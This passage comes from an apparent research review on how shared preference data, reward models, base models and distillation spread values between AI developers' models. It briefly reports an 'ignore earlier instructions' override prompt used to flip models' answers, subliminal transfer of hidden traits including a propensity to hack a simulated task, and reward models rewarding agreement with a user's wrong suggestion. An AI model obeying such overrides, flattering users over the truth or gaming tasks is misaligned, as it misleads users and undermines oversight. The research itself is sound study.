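Most frontier developers don't disclose their preference pairs, as Djuhera and colleagues note, so we can learn little about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini from the chains above. Meta disclosed more in 2023. It trained the reward models behind Llama 2 on about 1.5 million public preference pairs, many of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and 1.4 million of its own, according to Liu and colleagues. Meta found public data worth using even though it could afford to collect its own on a large scale. The Chinese developer of the InternLM2 reward models, by contrast, trained them on 2.4 million pairs that it didn't release.

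Frontier developers probably depend less on openly shared datasets and models than smaller teams do. They can pay for their own data, and their best judge is often their own model. Anthropic, for example, has Claude rank possible responses. Any links between frontier developers are more likely to come from the people they hire or the outputs of one another's models.

Wang and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still pay human specialists to annotate data, directly or through vendors, even though these developers have the strongest models. A vendor may work for several competitors at once. Scale AI supplied the annotators for four-fifths of HelpSteer3, and its customers included Google, OpenAI and Meta before Meta bought a 49% stake in it in June 2025.

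A shared vendor needn't lead to shared judgments, since each client can write its own instructions, as Nvidia did. But the vendor recruits and manages the annotators, and HelpSteer3 offers weak evidence that this affects their judgments. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer clearly better, while those from a second vendor, Translated, more often rated the two answers as close. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. Their other explanation is that Translated's annotators had easier prompts, to which different models gave answers of more similar quality. Firmness of judgment isn't the kind of value at issue here, and a proper test would need data from two clients of the same vendor, which the clients have no reason to publish.

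The other possible link is distillation without the teacher's permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was continuing to train on the outputs of American models. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of this charge in 2025, saying that it had not deliberately included text from OpenAI's models when pretraining the base model for R1, its reasoning model, but that some web pages in its data contained such text.

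The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic's figure counts exchanges rather than training examples. But even if only a tenth of those exchanges were used for training, that would be 1.6 million examples, more than Tülu 3 used for all of its instruction tuning. Anthropic said the campaigns mainly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, so few of the exchanges may have involved anything like the father's case. DeepSeek's reply describes how a developer can train on rivals' output without fraudulent accounts. People post chatbots' answers across the web, so any developer that pretrains on recent pages will pick up some of them.

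## How far preference data and reward models shape values

The second premise is that shared data affects models' values. Otherwise, it could not make different developers' models alike in their values. Researchers have tested this premise by training several models and changing one factor at a time, such as the base model, the dataset or the training method. Most of these experiments use open models with at most 11 billion parameters, so they are better evidence about open developers than about frontier ones.

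### Instruction tuning sets many stances early

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on two popular instruction-tuning datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Alpaca contains short tasks and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. The makers of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views. The team saved copies of each model during training and measured the copies' stances on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty.

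The two datasets gave the same base model different stances. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral share by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share and raised support by 0.15. These shifts match the training data, in which 72% of the WildChat conversations that touched on the tested topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The Qwen models also became more neutral after training on WildChat and more supportive after training on Alpaca, so each instruction-tuning dataset moved models from two companies in the same direction.

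Researchers examined 500 neutral conversations in WildChat and found that 62% were neutral because GPT-3.5 had more or less refused to answer, rather than because it had weighed both sides. A developer who trains on WildChat may therefore be teaching a model to repeat OpenAI's refusals from a few years ago, and could easily mistake the result for fairness.

### Most preference pairs contain no disagreement about values

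Bhatia and colleagues then trained the instruction-tuned models on preference data from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs from each. They compared DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model. They concluded that preference training on these datasets changes a model's values little or not at all.

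Their own figures for UltraFeedback are less uniform than that. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive stance.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A shift of 0.27 is about 70% as large as the WildChat shift that the team treats as strong evidence for instruction tuning. Support also rose and neutrality fell in all nine cases. A change of 0.05 or 0.10 hardly matters for one developer, but if many developers train on UltraFeedback and each model moves a little in the same direction, the models could still grow more alike.

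Even so, preference training usually changed models' values less than instruction tuning did, and the team had a good explanation. They estimated the stance of both answers in each pair and found that in most pairs the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same position (a small "value gap"). The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style. A pair like the one in the father's case would be unusual in either dataset. Filters such as Nvidia's, which drop pairs that annotators disagreed about, probably make such pairs even rarer.

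To test whether the data or the training methods were responsible, the team built a dataset with a wide value gap. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had a large Qwen model write one answer for and one against a position. This gave them 9,453 pairs, less than a sixth of the number they had used from UltraFeedback. In one version, the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected.

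These pairs changed the models' values a great deal. With DPO, the first version raised the smaller Llama model's support for abortion by 0.84, and the second raised its opposition by 0.90. The effect also depended on the training method. SimPO raised support for abortion by 0.43 but did not raise opposition, and PPO barely changed the same model's stance on abortion or immigration, probably because it strongly penalized departures from the starting model. PPO did produce large shifts in models that had been trained on Alpaca, but the paper prints identical figures there for a Llama and a Qwen model, so one set is probably a copying error.

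The number of developers who use a preference dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much it shapes a model's values. A widely shared dataset whose pairs differ only in style may have little effect on those values, while a few thousand pairs on contested questions can reverse a model's position on them.

### What happens when the data takes sides

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who are unrelated to the Skywork team, varied the balance of opinion in finer steps. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups chose different answers, such as 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans. They built 11 training datasets, in which the share of answers matching one group's majority rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then trained base models from Meta, Alibaba and the open OLMo project on each dataset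 and counted how often the trained models agreed with each group.

After training on data in which 70% of the answers were Democratic, models from all three families gave Democratic answers more than 70% of the time, the same kind of exaggeration as in the father's case. Models that wrote out some reasoning before answering stayed much closer to the proportions in the data. On questions the training data did not cover, the models shifted in the same direction but less, and making the data more lopsided than 70 to 30 added little.

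The order of training stages affected how long a model's political lean lasted. Liu and colleagues made 11 versions of one Llama model, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, and tried to bring each back to an even balance. A second round of instruction tuning on nearly balanced data did this for all 11. DPO on balanced data barely changed the models' lean, and the most partisan ones needed data with a clear majority of opposing opinions. Developers who add a round of DPO to another team's finished model may therefore keep much of that team's influence on its values, even if their own data is balanced.

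A model's training history can also affect how easily a user can talk it out of its values, even when a survey of those values shows no difference. Some of these models ended up neutral between the parties. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer. This flipped 58% of the answers it could have flipped in models that had been neutral since their first training stage, and 5% to 7% in models that had first leaned towards one party and then become neutral.

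In these experiments, the sequence of training methods affected the exaggeration more than the choice of base model did. The exaggeration persisted when the team mixed ordinary tasks into the data. But the data consisted of explicit opinions on the issues in the test, and most real preference data contains few such opinions. The base model has more influence where the data leaves a question open.

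### What the base model contributes

Bhatia and colleagues ran the wide-gap experiment on both a Llama and a Qwen model after the same instruction tuning on WildChat, so the results also allow a direct comparison of the base models. The following changes are averages of their DPO results over all 11 topics.

| Model | Change in support when trained to support | Change in opposition when trained to oppose |
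|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3 billion parameters) | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) | +0.44 | +0.23 |

Data in favour of these positions moved both models by nearly the same amount. Data against them moved Llama about twice as far as Qwen, and Llama moved further on all 11 topics. On action against climate change, Llama's opposition rose by 0.57 and Qwen's by 0.08. This is probably because a model needs more training to adopt an answer it rarely gave before. Two developers who use the same dataset could therefore end up with models that are close together on one issue and far apart on another.

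Reward models also start from base models, and they favour some views over others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the views they favour on controversial topics with those of different demographic groups. The models matched several groups' views poorly, and instructing them to favour a particular group's preferences was not enough to fix this.

Christian and colleagues looked for the source of such leanings in ten leading public reward models, some built on Llama 3 and others on Google's Gemma 2. They wrote 54 versions of a prompt asking for the best or worst thing ever in a single word, and recorded how highly each model ranked words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. The dictionary contains words of agency, which concern a person's own goals ("success", "capability"), and words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). When the prompt asked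 for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and only relative. The ten highest-scoring words of a Llama-based reward model included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so words about love and friendship still ranked near the top. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. In earlier work on ten such reward models, the same researchers could attribute a little over a quarter of the variation in word rankings to the base model. That is a large share for one factor, but most of the variation had other causes.

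The split was already present before any preference training. Pretrained Gemma and Llama models gave agency and communion words probabilities that differed in the same way. To compare the models' whole vocabularies, Christian and colleagues used the mathematics of RLHF in reverse. Training on a reward changes a model's probabilities, so the difference between any two models' probabilities can stand for the reward that would turn one model into the other. They scored every word as

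$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the word in Gemma and $q$ is its probability in Llama. The first factor stops very rare words from dominating. A word that rises from 10% to 60% scores about 0.63. A word that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores about 0.000003, although its probability has grown a thousandfold. Among some 85,500 words and word fragments, "Freedom" had the highest score for one pair of small models, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the team tried, and the gap mostly grew with the size of the models.

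A stricter test is to give both base models the same preference data. The team built one reward model on a small Llama and one on a small Gemma, and trained both with identical settings on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork's collection. The gap between them was widest at the beginning. During training, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "decision". But the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, before it had closed. In further runs on a different collection, using 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data left a smaller gap, and overcoming it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

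That figure doesn't hold for every base model. When Christian and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Qwen model, it favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did, and the gap between it and the Llama-based reward model remained in the largest run. Its lean towards communion may have grown on the Skywork data. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models also differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

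These results all come from one-word answers to an odd question. A preference for the word "freedom" is weak evidence for how a reward model would score three paragraphs about grab rails and care homes. A developer therefore has little basis for expecting a Llama-based reward model to favor the answer that respects the father's independence, even though his case involves both agency and communion. The team also didn't train pairs of assistants with the reward models to see how much of the difference carried over.

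### Eight ways to be polite about a cake

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, trained language models using all eight combinations of base model (instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1), feedback dataset (UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF) and algorithm (DPO or PPO). They then tested how each model traded honesty against kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that the speaker privately rates at one star out of five. The model must choose what the speaker would say from eight phrases, some bluntly truthful and others indirect, such as "not amazing".

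To turn these choices into values, they used a model of politeness from cognitive science, in which a speaker is more likely to choose a phrase the higher its total utility:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

The first term measures how well the phrase conveys the speaker's real opinion, and the second measures how good it will make the baker feel. The third measures how well it presents the speaker as having the mixture of honesty and kindness they want to project. The number $\phi$ describes that mixture, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The weights $\omega$ show how much each of the three aims matters to the speaker. The researchers estimated the weights and $\phi$ from each model's choices at intervals throughout preference training.

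Qwen put more weight than Llama on conveying the truth and less on how the speaker came across, regardless of the dataset and algorithm. The dataset also affected both models. UltraFeedback raised the weight on truth compared with HH-RLHF, while HH-RLHF produced more weight on the listener's feelings. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Murthy and colleagues concluded that the feedback dataset shifted the path set by the base model but did not make the two models' profiles converge.

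With PPO, the models did converge on one measure, $\phi$, which ended up at about 0.7 in all four runs regardless of the base model or dataset. With DPO, it went almost to 1 in Qwen and stayed lower in Llama. Unlike the DPO runs, the PPO runs all used ArmoRM, the reward model that also judged most of the Skywork pairs. Sharing a reward model may therefore have brought the models together on this measure where sharing preference pairs had not. However, the researchers didn't vary the reward model, so the algorithm could also be responsible, and the models' other weights still differed. They also trained for only one pass through the data, and longer training might have narrowed the remaining differences.

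### Training works best on answers the model already favours

If preference training and instruction tuning mostly make a base model's existing outputs more or less likely, a shared dataset should strengthen a common view more easily than it introduces a rare one. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, but they studied metaphors rather than values, so their results apply here only by analogy.

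Researchers instruction-tuned a Llama base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 that showed the format of a metaphor. They then asked it for 100 metaphors on each of five topics, none of which had appeared in the metaphor examples. For most topics, the model already used some images more often than others. The researchers then retrained it with one extra metaphor for each topic. When the extra example used the model's most common image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image made up only 1% to 12% of the answers. The model didn't adopt absurd images at all. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still most often called time a river.

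Repetition could overcome this resistance. Five to seven copies of an absurd metaphor about time, less than 1% of the training examples, were enough to install it. Fortier and colleagues tested only a small dataset and one base model, so their experiment can't settle whether the proportion or the number of copies matters. A dataset of a million examples would need several thousand copies if the proportion matters, but seven might be enough if the number does.

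If values behave in the same way, a few examples that favour letting the father decide could noticeably strengthen an answer that most base models give fairly often. The same examples would do much less to strengthen a view that base models rarely express, such as that his sons and daughters should not advise him at all. Shared data would then tend to make models agree on views that were already common in the web text they were trained on.

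### When developers also share a base model

Training different base models on the same feedback makes them more similar, but usually doesn't remove all their differences. Developers who also share a base model don't start with those differences. In the earlier example of two developers using one reward model, the trained models differed only because the starting models did.

A shared base model can also make models alike when their developers use different data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction-tuning dataset and on the other's, three times per combination to allow for chance. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in each resulting model, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. The models' bias scores grouped better by base model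 than by dataset.

OLMo and T5 differ greatly in both design and pretraining data, which probably made the base model's effect look larger than it would between two modern competitors. The training method also adjusted only a small set of added parameters. But Itzhak and colleagues found support for the same conclusion in fully trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much more alike. A tendency to be swayed by wording isn't a value, though it could affect a model's advice on a medical decision.

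These findings make shared base models a serious alternative explanation for any similarity between developers. Suppose two university groups build assistants on Llama, train them on UltraFeedback, and find that both put an elderly parent's independence first. UltraFeedback might explain the agreement, but so might Llama, in which case replacing the dataset might change very little. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to cross base models with datasets, as Murthy and colleagues did.

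A developer that borrows a reward model may also import the leanings of the base model it was built on. Amazon trained Rufus-Air on scores from a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3, so Qwen's leanings could have influenced the result even if Rufus-Air itself had started from a different base model. Christian and colleagues chose to study Llama and Gemma because so many leading reward models were built on them, and the ten models they studied came from only five developers. A team that downloads a different reward model for independence may well get one built on the same base model.

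A shared base model doesn't dictate a model's values. The 11 versions of Llama that sided with Democrats anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time all came from one base model, and differed only because Liu and colleagues had trained them on different opinions. A developer can build a distinctive model on a common base, but has to collect data that favors particular answers to contested questions. The popular preference datasets don't provide this on their own, since most of their pairs hardly touch such questions.

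Frontier developers generally train their own base models. This should help keep their models distinct, but how much depends on how different the base models are. Fortier and colleagues tested base models from Meta, Alibaba and the OLMo project that had not yet been trained on preference pairs. They asked the models to complete metaphors after an opening line in the style of a helpful assistant. Meta's Llama usually compared time to a river, while the other two compared it to a thief. But all three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge.

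## How values pass from one model to another through AI feedback and distillation

Developers who share neither a dataset nor a base model can still influence each other through their models. One developer can have another's model judge its answers, or can train on answers that the other's model wrote. Training on a model's answers should pass on more of its leanings than using it as a judge, because the model writes every word instead of only choosing among the answers it receives. The one direct comparison so far suggests the same. Both methods can also pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading the data.

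### How a judge's reading becomes a score

UltraFeedback shows how AI feedback works in practice. Cui and colleagues had four models answer each prompt and gave each model a principle to follow, such as being open about uncertainty. They then sent GPT-4 the prompt and all four answers in a single request, with the written standard for one quality, and had it score each answer from 1 to 5 and explain each score. They repeated this for three other qualities and averaged each answer's four scores. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average became the preferred one.

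Under the instruction-following standard, the judge assesses "alignment between output and intent". An answer that meets every requirement gets a 5, and one with minor deviations gets a 4. In a published example, a user asked when to take vitamin D. GPT-4 gave a 5 to an answer from a Llama 2 model and a 4 to its own answer, which it faulted for lack of detail.

This standard doesn't mention freedom or safety, so in the father's case GPT-4 would have to work out what the daughter intends. If it takes her to want her father somewhere safer, answer B does everything she asked and answer A falls slightly short. The scores might then look like this:

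| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (his freedom first) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B (his safety first) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |

If GPT-4 interprets her as wanting a way of helping him that he will accept, the scores swap, so A gets the 5 and wins. GPT-4's explanation might show which interpretation it used, but Cui and colleagues trained their reward model on these scores without the explanations.

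The choice of answers matters as much as the criteria. If none of the four models suggests finding out why the father keeps falling, the judge cannot favour that advice, even if someone might think it the best. Ten of the 17 models in UltraFeedback's pool were built on Meta's Llama, and some of those, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, had been trained on OpenAI models' outputs. A developer could change the criteria, the judge or the pool of models, but one that downloads the finished scores accepts all three.

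### What AI judges favour

AI judges also reward things that no criterion mentions. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on their outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the team instruction-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the tuned models against one another.

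The team's preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose two students each win 60% of their comparisons when their own teacher judges and 40% when the other's does. Each wins 50% on average, and 60 is 20% more than 50, so the score is 20%. For students built on a Mistral base model, the score was 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, and close to zero when they were GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero doesn't show that the judges are impartial, because two judges with the same preferences wouldn't favour their own students over each other's, and the measure would miss a bias they shared.

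The next table gives the results for GPT-4o and Gemini as the relation between judge and student changed.

| How the student is related to the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| It imitated the judge's answers | 23.6% |
| It imitated another student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| It imitated a close sibling of the judge | 8.9% |
| It imitated a more distant sibling of the judge | 2.8% |
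| It trained with DPO on the judge's preferences | 5.2% |

The bias weakened only slightly when a second model was placed between the judge and the student. Training on a judge's preferences produced much less bias than imitation did, but the students in the preference test had also started with human-written examples.

Style explains much of the bias. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) likewise found that students reproduce their teachers' typical sentence patterns on new prompts. So a developer that trains a model on GPT-4's answers and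 uses GPT-4 as the judge may be rewarding the model for sounding like GPT-4.

Reward models have similar preferences. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including three from the Skywork series, in *One Bias After Another*. They counted an answer as Gemma-like, for example, if it was more probable under Gemma than under a panel of other language models, and checked whether such answers got higher or lower scores. All five reward models favoured some language models' styles and penalised others'. On average, style accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers, but with certain language models it accounted for 4% to 16%.

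The same study also found biases that are closer to values than a preference for one company's phrasing. The reward models were worse at picking the correct answer when it opened with an admission of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues also took questions that each reward model could get right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then scored an answer that agreed with the user above the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time. The Skywork model that Amazon used to train Rufus-Air had the lowest rate. Training on such scores somewhat encourages a model to put agreeableness before honesty.

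*EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested values more directly, using answers that differed in the values they supported or in their style. When the reward models had no information about the user, they consistently preferred answers that fit secular and self-expressive values, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues had found with language models. They also gave style more weight than values, which suggests that a well-phrased answer could often get the higher score whichever side of the father's case it took.

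### Hidden traits and shared starting points

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from training data unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told a teacher model that it loved wolves, asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers. Then they trained a copy of the same model on 10,000 of these replies, without the instruction about wolves, and asked for its favourite animal. Under the model's standard prompt, the version that showed the strongest effect mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training.

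The effect is fragile. When Nief and colleagues changed the system prompt, the same student mentioned wolves only 20% of the time, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect also vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of a much smaller model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026), so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

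Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Call the shared starting parameters $\theta_0$, and suppose that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input, the teacher's output then moves by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output responds to each parameter. If the student also starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by

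$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's parameters therefore never move away from the teacher's, even if every input is a list of numbers. Since the teacher's change gave it a strong preference for wolves, the student tends to acquire some of that preference. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting parameters, because its $J$ is different and its parameters may not play the same roles as the teacher's.

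Experiments in which students learn from sampled numbers mostly support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. For example, Qwen named cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats, and 1.2% afterward. Tang and colleagues did find some transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They counted a run as successful only if the student's preference rose above that of every comparison student. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% succeeded, with a median gain of 2.5 points among those.

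A judge can pass on a hidden trait too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen model write number sequences and a cat-loving copy of it choose among them. DPO on those choices made the neutral model favour cats more, and DPO on the reversed choices made it favour them less, though a preference for pandas barely transferred. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge's scores in reinforcement learning and established transfer in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, about a 7% change in the likelihood of one animal's name relative to another's. When the judge came from a different model family, they detected no transfer. The judge's preference still affected its scores, but the strings it scored higher were not the ones that would have shifted the student's preference.

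This route requires the two models to share a starting point, which limits it between frontier developers because they generally train their own base models. If DeepSeek trained a model on Claude's answers, the model should mostly not pick up quirks this way that the answers did not express. Open developers are less protected because many of them build on Llama or Qwen. A company that uses one of its models to train the next may also pass on traits, which would make its models more like one another but not more like its competitors' models.

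Training a student to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token may be an exception. When Tang and colleagues did this, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and same-model pairs did not do consistently better. But the training signal included the teacher's probability for "bear" at every step, so the trait was not entirely hidden. A developer can read these probabilities from an open model but usually not from a rival's commercial service. Most of this research concerns favourite animals, which matter less than values. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends it to new abilities and a propensity to hack in a simulated task, but finds that the effect is sensitive to the exact setup.

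### What students pick up from ordinary answers

Developers usually distil by training a student on explanations, advice and solutions, which give it far more to imitate than lists of numbers do. Some of this text openly expresses the teacher's values. For example, Bhatia and colleagues' models learned GPT-3.5's habit of staying neutral from its conversations in WildChat. Two studies from October 2026 tested whether stances also pass through answers that don't express any, including to students built on different base models from the teacher's.

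Liu and colleagues reused the Llama models they had trained on partisan and other divided opinions as teachers. They paired teachers that leaned towards opposite groups and had each answer 5,000 questions from ordinary tests of language, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained students built on Llama, Qwen and OLMo on the answers. In every combination of teacher training, test and student, the students' leanings differed in the same direction as their teachers', even when the answers were solutions to arithmetic problems. The difference was smallest in the Qwen students.

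Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied how willing a model is to risk harming people to get a job done. They trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, rewarding one copy for accepting harm and the other for avoiding it. In a separate test that sets a business goal against a stated risk to people, the first copy avoided harm 25% of the time and the second 56%. Both copies then answered thousands of science and technical questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both answered correctly. The student models trained on these answers never saw a harmful request or a refusal.

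Students of the two teachers nevertheless made different choices in the harm test. Students built on Qwen2.5 avoided harm 59% of the time if they had learned from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31% if they had learned from the other. For students built on IBM's Granite, the figures were 52% and 28%. The gap between students was almost 90% as large as the gap between their teachers for Qwen2.5, and about three-quarters as large for Granite. When the teachers were built on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and it almost disappeared in the Granite students. Willingness to comply with openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, so a student can learn to avoid harm in the test's choices without also becoming more likely to refuse harmful requests.

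The two teachers would have written something different at only about 2% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the answers, and many of these were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". When Tang and Yen trained new students but kept them from learning from those tokens, the gap shrank by 59% in Granite and 29% in Qwen2.5. Excluding the same number of other tokens did not reliably shrink it. The teacher's leaning was therefore partly in small choices of wording that no reader would connect with harm, and partly somewhere the researchers didn't identify.

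These results are hard to reconcile with the failure of number sequences to carry traits between OLMo and Qwen. The difference may be due to natural language, because any model trained on the web has learned much the same associations between wordings and attitudes, while a slight excess of sevens has no such shared meaning. If this is right, the need for a shared starting point protects developers much less when they train on ordinary text.

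The experiments probably overstate what happens in practice. The researchers deliberately made their teacher models differ and trained each student on only one. Two commercial models may differ less, and developers such as Amazon blend several teachers. Blending seems to help, since mixing in answers from the unmodified teacher made Tang and Yen's students avoid harm more often.

### Filtering, rewriting and retraining

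Developers usually filter borrowed data, have another model rewrite it, and add training of their own. Any of these steps might replace the original model's values with the developer's. But in *Imprinting*, filtering for correct answers didn't stop the transfer, and filtering out the telltale words only reduced it.

Tang and Yen had three smaller models paraphrase the teachers' answers before training. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. The choice of rewriter also affected the students. When Ministral paraphrased the unmodified teacher's answers, a Qwen2.5 student became 14.5 percentage points less likely to avoid harm than before training. When Granite paraphrased them, it became 18.6 points more likely. A developer that uses a second model to remove the first model's influence may mostly be adding the second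 model's influence.

Later training can greatly change a student model without removing its teacher's influence. The table shows how often students avoided harm after two kinds of training on a publicly available safety dataset.

| Student and later training | Learned from the unmodified teacher | Learned from the harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, none | 46% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 52% | 39% |
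| Qwen2.5, instruction tuning | 3% | 3% |
| Granite, none | 45% | 28% |
| Granite, DPO | 73% | 66% |
| Granite, instruction tuning | 8% | 4% |

DPO made all the students more careful but left a gap between them. Instruction tuning nearly closed the gap, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a second round of instruction tuning can reset a political lean that DPO mostly leaves in place. But instruction tuning narrowed the gap by making every student reckless, and the students also became less accurate. A developer can overwrite inherited values, but has to test whether the new values are better.

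Developers can also adjust a borrowed preference dataset before training on it, so they need not accept its biases. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) weighted each pair in a Skywork dataset according to its effect on chosen benchmarks. The resulting reward model was 14 points more accurate on questions where style favours the wrong answer, though it did worse on some safety questions. Applying the method to values would be harder, because the developer would first need a benchmark that specifies which answer about the father is right.

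The most promising reply is that a developer can use another developer's model as the judge but write its own criteria, as the Apertus team did with its charter. How well this works depends on how closely the judge follows those criteria. Instructions weren't enough to correct the reward models Elle tested, but a general language model that reads a detailed charter may do better.

A developer with its own charter would need new answers as well as new criteria, because the two answers in most pairs in the popular datasets don't take opposite sides. When Bhatia and colleagues reversed the preference labels in their wide-gap dataset, DPO moved a model in the opposite direction, but they had commissioned answers that took opposite sides.

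## Whether models from different developers hold the same values

The third premise is that models from different developers come to hold similar values. If models pick up leanings from each other through shared datasets, AI judges and training on each other's answers, the finished models should be somewhat similar. Test results seem to conflict. On one test, ten American and Chinese models have almost identical priorities. On another, where models judge the same quarrels, one model blames people four times as often as a rival does.

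Both results can be right. Models from different developers mostly agree about which values usually matter more, but they disagree a good deal about particular cases and about how harshly to judge them.

### Ten values in nearly the same order

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models from ten developers, five American and five Chinese, 15,000 questions that each asked them to choose one of four actions. The questions were based on 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, study, relationships or ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and a Qwen model each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of the basic human values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, benevolence, tradition and power. The researchers then grouped these actions into fours to make the questions.

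This gives each model a profile of ten numbers, the share of its choices that went to each value. Random choice would give every value about 10%. Huang and colleagues compared the profiles by correlation, which is 1 if two profiles rise and fall exactly together, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. Every pair of models scored between 0.99 and 1.00, while pairs drawn from 47 American participants scored from −0.79 to 0.98.

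These figures compare averages, which can match even when individual answers differ. Suppose one model puts the father's freedom first whenever a doctor has found him mentally competent, and another does so whenever a neighbour looks in on him. If each condition holds in half of a large set of such cases, independently of the other, both models put freedom first half the time, but they disagree in half the cases.

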